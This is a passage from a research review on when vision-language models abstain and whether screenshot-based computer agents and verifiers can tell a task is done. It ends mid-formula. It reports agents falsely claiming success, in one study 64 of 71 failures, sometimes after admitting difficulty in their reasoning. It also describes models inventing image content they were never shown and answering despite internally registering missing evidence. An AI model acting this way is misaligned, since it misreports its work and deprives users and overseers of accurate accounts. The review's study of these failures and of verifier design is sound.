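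VB shows less about abstention than its subject suggests. A careful person could answer yes or no to all 300 scored questions, so abstaining is never the right answer and GPT-5's 78 abstentions all count as over-abstention. Tripathi wrote some questions that call for abstention, such as whether the correct mailbox is identifiable in a photograph that doesn't show which one is meant, but he left them out of the main scores. He also reports results by type of obstacle only for a small group of questions about what one person in the picture can know of another's view, so VB can't show whether darkness, distance or an obstruction causes the most trouble.

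### Birds that have to be heard

Some closely related birds look so alike that a birdwatcher needs to hear them to tell them apart. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test models. The question always asks for the species, so its wording doesn't reveal whether the photograph is enough to identify the bird.

The difficult photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify each other's pictures of wild organisms. A program looked for birds that the volunteers could identify only to the genus, a group of closely related species, and searched the discussion for the reason. An expert checked part of the results. The set has 3,253 unanswerable photographs, in which the picture is too poor, the bird's angle or an obstruction hides the key feature, or the identification depends on the bird's call. It also has 31,885 answerable photographs covering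 3,442 species.

More of the unanswerable photographs show crows and ravens than any other genus. The genus has 53 species, and if the local ones differ mainly in their calls, even a sharp photograph shows only that the bird is a crow or raven. If a user asks for the species, a good reply would give the genus and ask for a recording. Lawrence and colleagues, in their conference abstract, also list range and season as deciding cues, and the user might be able to provide those just by saying where and when they took the picture.

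Even when the photograph showed enough to identify the species, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro named it correctly less than 13% of the time. Lawrence and colleagues also measured whether models were less certain about the unanswerable photographs than the answerable ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance. The six general-purpose models scored between 39 and 46, so they tended to be slightly more certain about the unanswerable photographs. This may be partly because the birds in those photographs were probably better known, on average, than the thousands of species in the answerable set, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both named their genus correctly more often.

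The models' written answers were no more dependable. They seldom abstained unless the user mentioned that they could. InternVL3's abstention rate on unanswerable photographs ranged from roughly 3% to 23% across 15 phrasings of the same question. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67%, but Lawrence and colleagues report this only for unanswerable photographs, so the instruction may simply have made the model refuse more often whether or not the photograph showed the answer.

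When models abstained, they usually cited poor picture quality. Qwen2.5-VL gave the right reason in every case where the picture was poor, but when the problem was the angle or an obstruction, it cited quality 42% of the time. Almost no model ever cited the need to hear the bird. Among the models for which Lawrence and colleagues give a breakdown, all but one abstained at similar rates whatever the problem was. The exception abstained noticeably less often when the call was missing. Giving the wrong reason does practical harm because a user who is told that the picture is too blurry will go back with a better lens, even though a sharper picture of the same crow won't help.

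### Missing, misleading and non-visual evidence

These tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison within one test in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. They gave six models frames from videos of home interiors and 1,636 questions the models should abstain from answering, grouped by what prevents an answer. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was an abstention. The table shows how often two of the models, and people, abstained.

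| Obstacle to answering | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video did not record the fact | Who put the vase on the table? | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Somebody would have to open or handle something | What is inside the box? | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question has a false premise | What is the teddy bear made of? (there is no bear) | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
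| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Several objects fit the description | What is on the white cabinet? | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |

The models did best on questions about facts that the video had not recorded. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is much smaller than the commercial models, abstained on 83% of these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception and abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions in every category. Despite the good scores, some replies were strange. In an example from the supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, a model was asked "Who repaired the stair railing?" and replied that a person in a white shirt had done it.

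Questions that need non-visual evidence therefore produce some of the models' best results and some of their worst. Models often decline to say who put a vase on a table, yet when asked for a bird's species they almost never say that its call is missing. A likely explanation is that models can learn to decline the vase question from its wording alone, because a picture of a room rarely shows who did something in the past. "What is the species of this bird?" can usually be answered from the picture, and only knowledge of the particular genus reveals that this photograph is an exception. The white cabinet question fits the same explanation, because it would be answerable in a room with one white cabinet, and the model has to notice that there are two. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and it fits questions about matters of taste poorly, since the models mostly answered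 those even though the wording shows that a picture can't settle them.

Misleading evidence is probably the hardest for most models, though this depends on what counts as success. In SpatialUncertain, seven of the eight models abstained less often on misleading views than on fully hidden objects, and GPT-5-mini abstained about equally rarely on both. If a true answer to a misleading view also counts as a success, five models still did worse on misleading views. The other three, InternVL3-8B, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, did worse on hidden objects because they hardly ever abstained, which is the only sound response to a hidden object. Some of their successes on misleading views must have been luck, since random guessing gives the true relation a quarter of the time.

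## Why do models answer without enough evidence?

A model that states the width of an ottoman it can't see may have failed to detect that the ottoman is hidden, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. In the second case, the model has the information it needs to abstain but doesn't act on it. Researchers have looked for causes in the training examples, in the numbers a model computes before it writes anything, and in newer training that rewards long reasoning.

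### What training on answers leaves out

Developers train a vision-language model on examples that each contain an image V, a question Q and an answer A. Training reduces the model's loss, the average of −log p(A | Q, V), which is low when the model gives a high probability to the answer in the example. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this loss can barely distinguish a model that reads the image from one that ignores it.

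Their first proposition compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores images:

loss when ignoring images − loss when using them = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is, so the difference in loss is the uncertainty that the image removes once the question is known. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the image and gives "yellow" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.20, while a model that always identifies the colour correctly has a loss of zero. For cars in four equally common colours, a model that ignores the image has an average loss of 1.39, about seven times as much.

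The proposition assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match the true probabilities exactly. Even then, it doesn't show that training produces a model that ignores images, since such a model still has a slightly higher loss. For that step, Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that the language model has learned enough from a lot of text before training on images to predict many answers from the wording, which leaves the visual part little error to learn from.

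To see how much images help in practice, they put 4,751 questions from ten existing collections to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models. The last column is the share of questions the models answered without mentioning that the image was missing.

| Questions about | Right without image | Right with image | Gain | Answered without image |
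|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical cases (MedXpertQA) | 41 | 43 | 1 | 80 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57 | 60 | 3 | 86 |
| College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 73 |
| Lecture videos (Video-MMMU) | 39 | 49 | 11 | 71 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61 | 74 | 13 | 75 |
| Pathology (PathVQA) | 28 | 46 | 18 | 49 |
| Chest radiographs (VQA-RAD) | 31 | 67 | 36 | 48 |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 34 | 88 | 54 | 61 |
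| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9 | 84 | 75 | 33 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12 | 89 | 77 | 39 |

These gains depend on the models and on lucky guesses, so they are not estimates of I(A; V | Q). The MMMU-Pro row is especially doubtful because a length limit cut off long answers. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so its contribution to the gains comes from a small and unrepresentative subset.

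As the argument predicts, the models answered without the image most often where the image added least. But the collections where it added little are mostly multiple-choice. The pattern nearly disappears among multiple-choice questions alone, and it disappears among open-ended ones, so the format may have prompted the answers. The models also answered 39% of the questions about documents they had not received. Seeing the image raised scores by 77 points on those questions, so a small gain from looking can't explain why the models answered them.

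Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition can. If every training example includes the right image, the loss is unaffected by what the model does when the image is absent or wrong. Training leaves that behaviour open. They then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = sum over images v of p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

If one kind of image dominates the sum, the model in effect answers about that kind of image. Because people tend to publish noteworthy pictures, this would help to explain the diseases that Gemini 3 Pro invented.

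Averaging over likely images is an assumption about how the model works, and answers alone can hardly confirm it. If the model's image probabilities match the training data, the sum equals the language prior p(a | q), the probability of an answer given only the question's wording. A model that represents a typical X-ray could therefore give the same replies as one that has only learned which words tend to follow the question.

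The claim that training does not prevent this behaviour has better evidence. Ahmed and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only correct images and answers. Its accuracy on correct images rose from 49% to 56%, but the share of blank or wrong images on which it produced a mirage rose from 45% to 96%. When they added blank images paired with a reply saying the image was blank, mirages fell to zero on blank images but stayed at 92% on wrong images, so the model had learned to decline only in the situation it was trained on.

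The rise to 96% may be partly due to the length of the training answers, most of which were very short. Just instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate from 45% to 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from the lack of examples of declining and how much from a learned habit of replying in a word or two, though both come from training on answers.

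The premise doesn't hold for every model, because some developers include examples with missing images in training, as OpenAI did for gpt-5-thinking. The second proposition also doesn't directly cover a photograph in which an armchair hides the ottoman, because the model has the right image. It could be extended to such photographs if annotators tend to skip questions they can't answer, or fill in what they know from elsewhere, since the training data would then contain few examples of anyone declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

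### Signals that don't reach the answer

As a model processes a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the question is answerable. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains information about answerability, whatever the model writes.

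He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, used probes on questions about ordinary, unedited photographs. One model wrote the questions, He and Chen discarded those whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, and another model checked the remaining unanswerable ones against the pictures. That left 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable. A manual check of 100 found 93% of the labels correct.

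They tested eleven models in two ways on 300 of these questions. In direct answering, a model received only the image and the question. In explicit judgment, it had to say whether the question was answerable, yes or no.

| Models | Mode | Unanswerable questions recognised | Answerable questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open models | Direct answering | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| 8 open models | Explicit judgment | 78.0% | 77.2% |
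| 3 closed models | Direct answering | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| 3 closed models | Explicit judgment | 94.9% | 68.4% |

Asking whether a question is answerable hints that it may not be, and the closed models then rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. But a general readiness to say no doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the two groups judged 78% and 82% of all the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

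The probes suggest that the model's hidden states contain much the same information about whether a question is answerable even when the model isn't asked to judge it. He and Chen scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen answerable question and a randomly chosen unanswerable one in the right order. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a probe built from hidden states recorded during explicit judgment reached 0.92, and the same probe reached 0.90 on hidden states from direct answering. The questions' wording is unlikely to explain these scores, because a probe that had only the question, or only the image, did no better than chance.

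*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found a similar gap with video. It used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs, in which one item has a definite outcome and the other doesn't. In 202 pairs an opaque wall hides the outcome. In 500 the video stops before something unpredictable, such as tumbling dice, has settled. The other 702 keep the full video but ask something it can't answer, sometimes a nonsensical question, such as how much a colour weighs.

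With an ordinary prompt, the 16 models abstained on between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable items. They seldom abstained wrongly, so they had room to be more cautious. Telling them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised every model's abstention rate on these items. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30% to 83%, while its wrong abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Wrong abstentions rose more for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, from 3% to 26%.

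Some models rarely noticed that a video had stopped too early, which these averages hide. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort abstained on 0.1% of those videos but on 15% of the flawed questions about the same kinds of scene. In these scenes, all 16 models did better on the flawed questions than on the videos that stopped too early. The gap was smaller in the scenes with walls, where the flawed questions are about details that nobody could observe and so may sound normal. This is consistent with models often abstaining because of a question's wording. Wu and colleagues saw the same thing in models they had trained to abstain, which gave the same reply to a question whatever room the video showed. However, the breakdown in *TRAPSBench* comes from an earlier run and implies an average of about 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 49% in the main results, so small differences deserve little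 weight.

Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on one type of pair and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the twelve combinations gave AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91. The best probe was trained on videos with walls and tested on flawed questions about unobstructed videos, so it can't simply have detected walls. The results were about as good when the researchers used only items that the model had wrongly answered. All these AUROCs are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of 37 layers, chosen using the test labels.

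### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. For example, the hidden state may reveal whether a photograph was taken indoors, even when the model doesn't use that information to answer a question about a banana. To find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

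Pramono and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for answerable items from the average for unanswerable ones, then added the resulting direction to the hidden state while the model was writing. When the prompt mentioned "I don't know", this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the direction instead cut its abstention on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%. With an ordinary prompt, adding the direction raised abstention only from 0% to 1%. The direction can evidently affect whether Qwen abstains, but something about the ordinary prompt blocks the effect. This doesn't happen in all such models, since adding the direction in LLaVA-Video-7B worked about equally well with either prompt.

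Whether the model abstained depended on the kind of disturbance. Directions taken from the videos that stop early had little effect on other types of item, raising abstention only from 11% to 15%. However, each test used only 50 pairs, and the signal may have less effect at its natural strength than under a strong artificial push.

He and Chen tried to use the signal by training a model so that its hidden states during direct answering would resemble those during explicit judgment. This improved its decisions to answer or abstain by less than one percentage point over similar training without that step. The signal also doesn't seem to generalize broadly. A classifier they trained partly on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.93 on their own photographs, but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.58 on UNK-VQA, two earlier collections of unanswerable questions. The good transfers in *TRAPSBench* were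 all between scenes from one simulator. Models seem to register some kinds of missing evidence, but these results don't establish that they generally know when they can't answer.

Probes may also help show whether a model imagines an image or just follows the wording, which replies alone can't settle. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both happen. Ben-Levi and colleagues rephrased questions until a model's reply changed from one that resembled its reply without the image to one that seemed to need the image. Probes that compared the hidden states behind the two replies told them apart in 96–97% of cases on radiology questions, where the wording offers few clues. The probes did less well on expert multiple-choice questions, where a model can rely on the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models form false visual content on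 the radiology questions and use textual shortcuts on the multiple-choice ones.

That reading is quite speculative. The researchers label a reply mirage-like if the model gives nearly the same reply without the image, which can also happen when the model reads the image properly but would have guessed right without it. The probes detect this label, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether two separate mechanisms cause it.

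### Training for reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on text questions, models that work through a problem step by step detect missing information less often than those that don't. The study tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. A typical example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.

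In their main comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tested two models that had been trained further for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, against the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often made up the missing information. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

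*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 24% is an average over just two pairs of models. Kirichenko and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. They suspect that a reward for definite correct answers discourages "I can't tell". But on questions with missing context, the kind closest to an uninformative photograph, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. Reasoning can't have caused that drop. The researchers suggest a shortage of examples with missing context, which would fit Ahmed and colleagues' account.

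Later work supports the finding for text, with exceptions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models. In the reasoning versions, abstention lagged much further behind accuracy on answerable questions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. Part of the test came from *AbstentionBench*, so it is not a fully independent check. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which uses medical questions, switching on the thinking mode of Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain.

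*DeclineCraft* (2026), a test in which models look up documents before answering, has the result that is hardest to explain simply. Switching on thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 percentage points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in seven others. Thinking also turned many abstentions into denials of the question's premise, so not every lost abstention became a guess. These results don't strictly contradict *AbstentionBench*, which compared models with and without reasoning training, because *DeclineCraft* switched thinking on and off in models that had all had that training.

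Results with images are just as mixed. In Wu and colleagues' test of home videos, reasoning steps helped the smallest model a little and made the larger ones worse. In *TRAPSBench*, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 points, but the thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often on flawed questions about chaotic scenes than the ordinary version (72% against 82%). How developers train a model to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons.

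### Different causes for different gaps

The training account has the best support for missing and wrong images, since Ahmed and colleagues made mirages much more common by training on answers alone and removed them on blank images by adding examples. It explains less well why one model does so much better than another, because the basic loss is much the same for all of them.

When an object is hidden, a more important cause seems to be that the model registers this but answers anyway. Models in the furnished virtual rooms usually registered that the ottoman was out of sight, and the probe results are consistent with this. Training may still be responsible, because a model may never have learned to refuse when it registers that an object is hidden, as He and Chen suspect.

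Birds that can be identified only by their call are a harder case. Models were no less certain about the unanswerable bird photographs than about the answerable ones, so they may have no signal that these questions are unanswerable. If so, asking the model whether the question is answerable would help less than it did with He and Chen's photographs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained far less often with a misleading image than with no image. The image clearly changed its behaviour, which doesn't fit the idea that models ignore images. A likelier explanation is that models rely on apparent size, because the object that looks bigger in a training photograph usually is bigger. None of the probe studies tested whether they do.

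Reasoning training can change how often models make any of these errors, but it can't be their original cause, because models without that training, such as LLaVA-Video-7B, make them too.

### What a reasoning trace shows

The missing-image tests showed that a reasoning model can write steps that look like a record of how it examined an image even when it was given no image. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and in 87–99% of them the model had described something the video didn't show. A trace that mentions a ball rolling left behind the wall is therefore no evidence that the model saw it roll.

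Models can express doubt in their reasoning traces and still answer. In text-only tests, Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the traces than in the final replies, which stayed definite. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models typically identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning and then continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that text models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. In *TRAPSBench*, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in 24% of the traces behind its unsupported answers, the highest share of any model examined.

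A better check is to ask the model the same question with the image removed or replaced. If the same details appear in the trace, they probably didn't come from the image. If the details change, the image had some influence, but the model may still have relied on the wrong part of it.

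## Can a software agent tell from a screenshot that its task is done?

A screenshot-based agent is a vision-language model that operates software by looking at images of the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It has to judge whether its task is done from the partial evidence on the screen, though it can often look for what the screen leaves out.

### How an agent works and what it sees

Suppose a user asks an agent to mark five unread invoice emails as read. A controlling program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model usually writes some reasoning and then chooses one action, such as a click. The program performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or can't finish, or the program reaches a step limit, such as 50 or 100. Long tasks produce many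 screenshots, so the program may drop the older ones. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept only the last ten in their tests for *Agentic Reward Modeling*.

Each action changes the state of the whole computer, including its files, settings and running programs, but the agent sees only what the computer draws:

new state = E(old state, action)

screenshot = D(new state)

E is the computer's response to the action, and D is the drawing of the screen. Whether the task is done depends on the computer's new state, which the screenshot may not show.

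A spreadsheet can show the right number in a cell whether or not the file on disk contains it. A setting in a collapsed menu isn't on the screen, and a background process may still be copying files after its window has closed. A web page may show a new delivery address that the server has not confirmed, or has rejected. A screenshot that looks wrong can also be hard to interpret. *Tactile* lists possible causes of a failed step, including an out-of-date view, a click in the wrong place and a program that didn't respond.

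### False reports of success

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable an agent's own report of its success is. It used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs and a script then checks the result. The agent fully solved 290 of them, and its average score of 82.9 was above the human reference of 72.4. But it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. It had an action for reporting failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

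The agent claimed success in 92% of the runs that succeeded and 90% of those that failed. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so the claim was almost no evidence of success. Reading it would have lowered a user's estimate of the chance of failure only from 19.7% to 19.3%.

Agents were sometimes more candid in their reasoning than in their claims. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and then declared the task done. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that checks for such remarks, repeated actions and other signs of difficulty. At one setting, it caught 42% of failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs, but it was weak on quick failures in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Their figures don't show how many failures involved hidden state, since an agent can also fail by misreading a visible error or misunderstanding the task.

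Agents that don't use screenshots also make false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that write code to operate personal apps and compared their claims with the apps' databases. Agents that explicitly signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures.

A web page can wrongly indicate that a task succeeded. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 website tasks twice, once normally and once with a fault added. In one group of faults, the site returned a success message but left the server unchanged. A competent user could discover this by reading the saved data again, yet six leading agents failed 70% of these runs. Those agents read the page's underlying text, so better image reading wouldn't have helped them. Across all the faults, in 75% of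 their failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots. Most of these agents' failures (57%) were of another kind, such as repeating an action without progress. The agents completed at most about a third of the tasks even on the normal sites, so they often didn't get far enough to make a false claim. On tasks that mainly required checking the result, the success rate of the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 49% to 16% when the faults were added. The success rate of people attempting a smaller set of such tasks for the first time fell from 95% to 85%.

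### The "Do Not Disturb" switch

Cui and colleagues describe an agent asked to silence notifications on Ubuntu. The agent opened a panel and found the "Do Not Disturb" switch, which was off. It tried to click the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The click may have missed, or the panel may have timed out first. According to Cui and colleagues, the screenshot doesn't show whether the switch is on, but the agent reported success.

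A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an agent completed its task. Here the verifier was a second agent, which judged the screenshots from before and after the click inconclusive. It took a new screenshot and saw a notification about software updates. It treated this as a possible sign of failure, though the notification might have been left over from before the click. It opened the wrong menu, closed it, found the right panel and saw that the switch was still off. After confirming this with several typed commands, it reported failure with high confidence.

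The verifier was following a three-stage method called VAGEN. In the first stage, it reads the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and stops if these are enough to reach a verdict. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and opinions, which might mislead the verifier. In the second stage, it picks out earlier screenshots that might help. It moves to the third only if those are also inconclusive, and then examines the live computer by typing commands, running short programs or clicking through the interface.

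Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other verifiers on OSWorld runs by two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model. Every verifier used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages in the table are measured against human judgments.

| Verifier | Evidence it uses | Accuracy on Claude runs | Accuracy on UI-TARS runs | Approved UI-TARS runs that had failed |
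|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 73.8 | 79.8 | 31.6 |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7 | 86.7 | 23.4 |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and the agent's text and actions | 84.7 | 85.3 | 25.2 |
| ProRe | Summary of the run and new probing | 87.3 | 88.4 | 19.8 |
| VAGEN | Selected screenshots and, if needed, new probing | 92.9 | 93.4 | 11.5 |

The accuracy figures for UI-TARS make every verifier look better than it is, because about 70% of those runs had failed and a verifier that rejected everything would be about 70% accurate. The last column is more informative, and shows that nearly a third of the UI-TARS runs that the last-screenshot verifier approved had failed.

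Reading the agent's own words helped slightly with the stronger agent and hurt slightly with the weaker one. Cui and colleagues suspect that weaker agents describe more things that didn't happen. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also found that model judges treated confident wording as evidence that a task was complete.

VAGEN's accuracy was lower when measured against OSWorld's own scripts, at 83.1% and 85.0%. By that standard, removing all the tools it used to gather new evidence from the live computer cut its accuracy on the Claude runs from 83.1% to 78.5%.

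### Judging a recording more carefully

A verifier can also make better use of the screenshots it already has. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. It gives each run a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and a yes-or-no outcome score for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full process credit and still fail on outcome.

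The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion. If the task is to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, early screenshots score highly for identifying the product and later ones for the purchase. The verifier examines the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so that it doesn't miss a decisive image among dozens. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, relying on the screenshots if the two conflict. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an item left in the shopping cart.

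To test it, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, a set of runs by the agent Fara-7B with human labels for both process and outcome. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table shows the error rates on outcome, in percent. A false positive is a failed run that the verifier approved, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejected.

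| Verifier | Model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

When given a newer model, the older verifiers approved fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier approved the fewest failures, though it still rejected nearly a third of the successes. When judging process, its false-positive rate was 4% on the first set and 20% on the second, and its false-negative rate was 24% and 29%.

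The 8% is probably a better guide than the 1%, which comes from the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues used while developing the verifier. But the second set's figures imply that only about 18 of its 106 runs succeeded, so its 31% false-negative rate comes from just five or six runs.

The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. When the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 outcome labels, 31 from success to failure. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at some UPS locations because the services sounded normal, then found that no screenshot showed them. Some annotators may also have deferred to the verifier. More importantly for hidden state, the outside annotators judged only the recorded run. If a website displayed a confirmation for an order that its server never stored, the annotator and the verifier could both approve the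 run, and CUAVerifierBench would count the verifier's verdict as correct.

### Gathering evidence for what is still unresolved

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits verification between two models. The first, the Judge, turns the task into a list of checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It rules the task a failure if any check is violated, and a success only if all are satisfied. Otherwise it sends the unresolved checks to the second model, the Probe, which looks for evidence on the live computer. The Judge then updates its list, and can call on the Probe at most twice.

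What the Judge directs the Probe to look for affects whether the check succeeds. If the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves failure. GPT-5.4, acting as the Judge, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict, while the trained Judge directed the Probe to find a slide without notes. In another case, the trained Judge named the menu that contained a setting, and the Probe found it in two steps. Without the location, the Probe searched for nine steps and failed.

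Wang and colleagues trained the Judge on OSWorld runs whose true outcome they knew. They gave larger rewards for correct verdicts and larger penalties for wrong ones when the Judge hadn't probed. The trained Judge agreed with OSWorld's scripts 74.1% of the time with no probing and 82.0% with up to two rounds. It reached 77.5% on phone tasks and 62.8% on websites.

The researchers conclude that strategy matters more than model size, but their results support this only in part. Their trained Judge was a small model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). On OSWorld, it scored practically the same as untrained GPT-5.4, which scored 81.9%, while an untrained Judge of the same small size scored 73.7%. The trained Judge's clear lead in agreement came from the phone and web tasks. Its Probe also used at most about half as many tokens (fragments of text) as when GPT-5.4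 was the Judge.

### Three ways to check

A user or developer can read the last screenshot, probe the interface, or inspect the underlying state, such as a file or database.

| Method | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the last screenshot | Anything off the screen, and false messages of success | Little, since it needs no access to the computer |
| Probing the interface | Facts that no menu or page displays, and settings the verifier fails to find | A second agent run on the live computer, which may change what it inspects |
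| Querying the underlying state | Valid results that the check's author didn't anticipate | Access to files or servers and, for a fixed test, a separate check for each task |

In Cui and colleagues' tests on the Claude runs, a verifier that could probe the live computer used an average of 17 steps and 12 images per verdict, compared with 6 steps and 5 images when it could only look through the recording. The Universal Verifier never touches the live computer, but it still needed about 65 model calls for one typical run with 47 screenshots. A verifier that can type commands can also delete a file by accident, so Cui and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment and limiting it to reading where possible.

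Querying the state gives the most direct answer and can catch extra changes. In the invoice example, checking the mail server reveals a sixth email that the agent marked by mistake. But verifiers often can't query the state, for instance when another company owns the website. Cui and colleagues also could not use typed commands on phones.

Scripts that query the state can also be too strict. When Cui and colleagues reviewed the Claude runs, they found no failures among those the scripts had approved, but both reviewers agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 rejected runs had succeeded. In one, the task was to name a photograph after the mountain it showed. The script rejected the agent's answer, "Mount Huashan", although it accepted "Mount Hua" and "Huashan Mountain".

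An agent can check its work using accessibility data, which programs provide for screen readers. This takes less effort than a full probe, and the agent can find out whether a checkbox is selected without interpreting pixels. *Tactile*, a tool that gives agents this data, raised one agent's success rate on Mac tasks from 41% to 50%, though that figure doesn't isolate the benefit of better checking. The data can also be incomplete or out of date.

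### How a false "done" becomes a reward

Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. A verifier often decides which attempts earn the reward. If it wrongly approves an attempt in which the "Do Not Disturb" switch stayed off, training makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely, including reporting success without checking.

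Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts and the verifier approves two, but only one of those two succeeded. The approved attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Both approved attempts get an advantage of about 2.65 and the other 14 get −0.38, so training reinforces the false success as strongly as the real one.

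This problem is worse for weak agents. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the verifier is right with probability a, whether the run succeeded or failed, Cui and colleagues' analysis implies:

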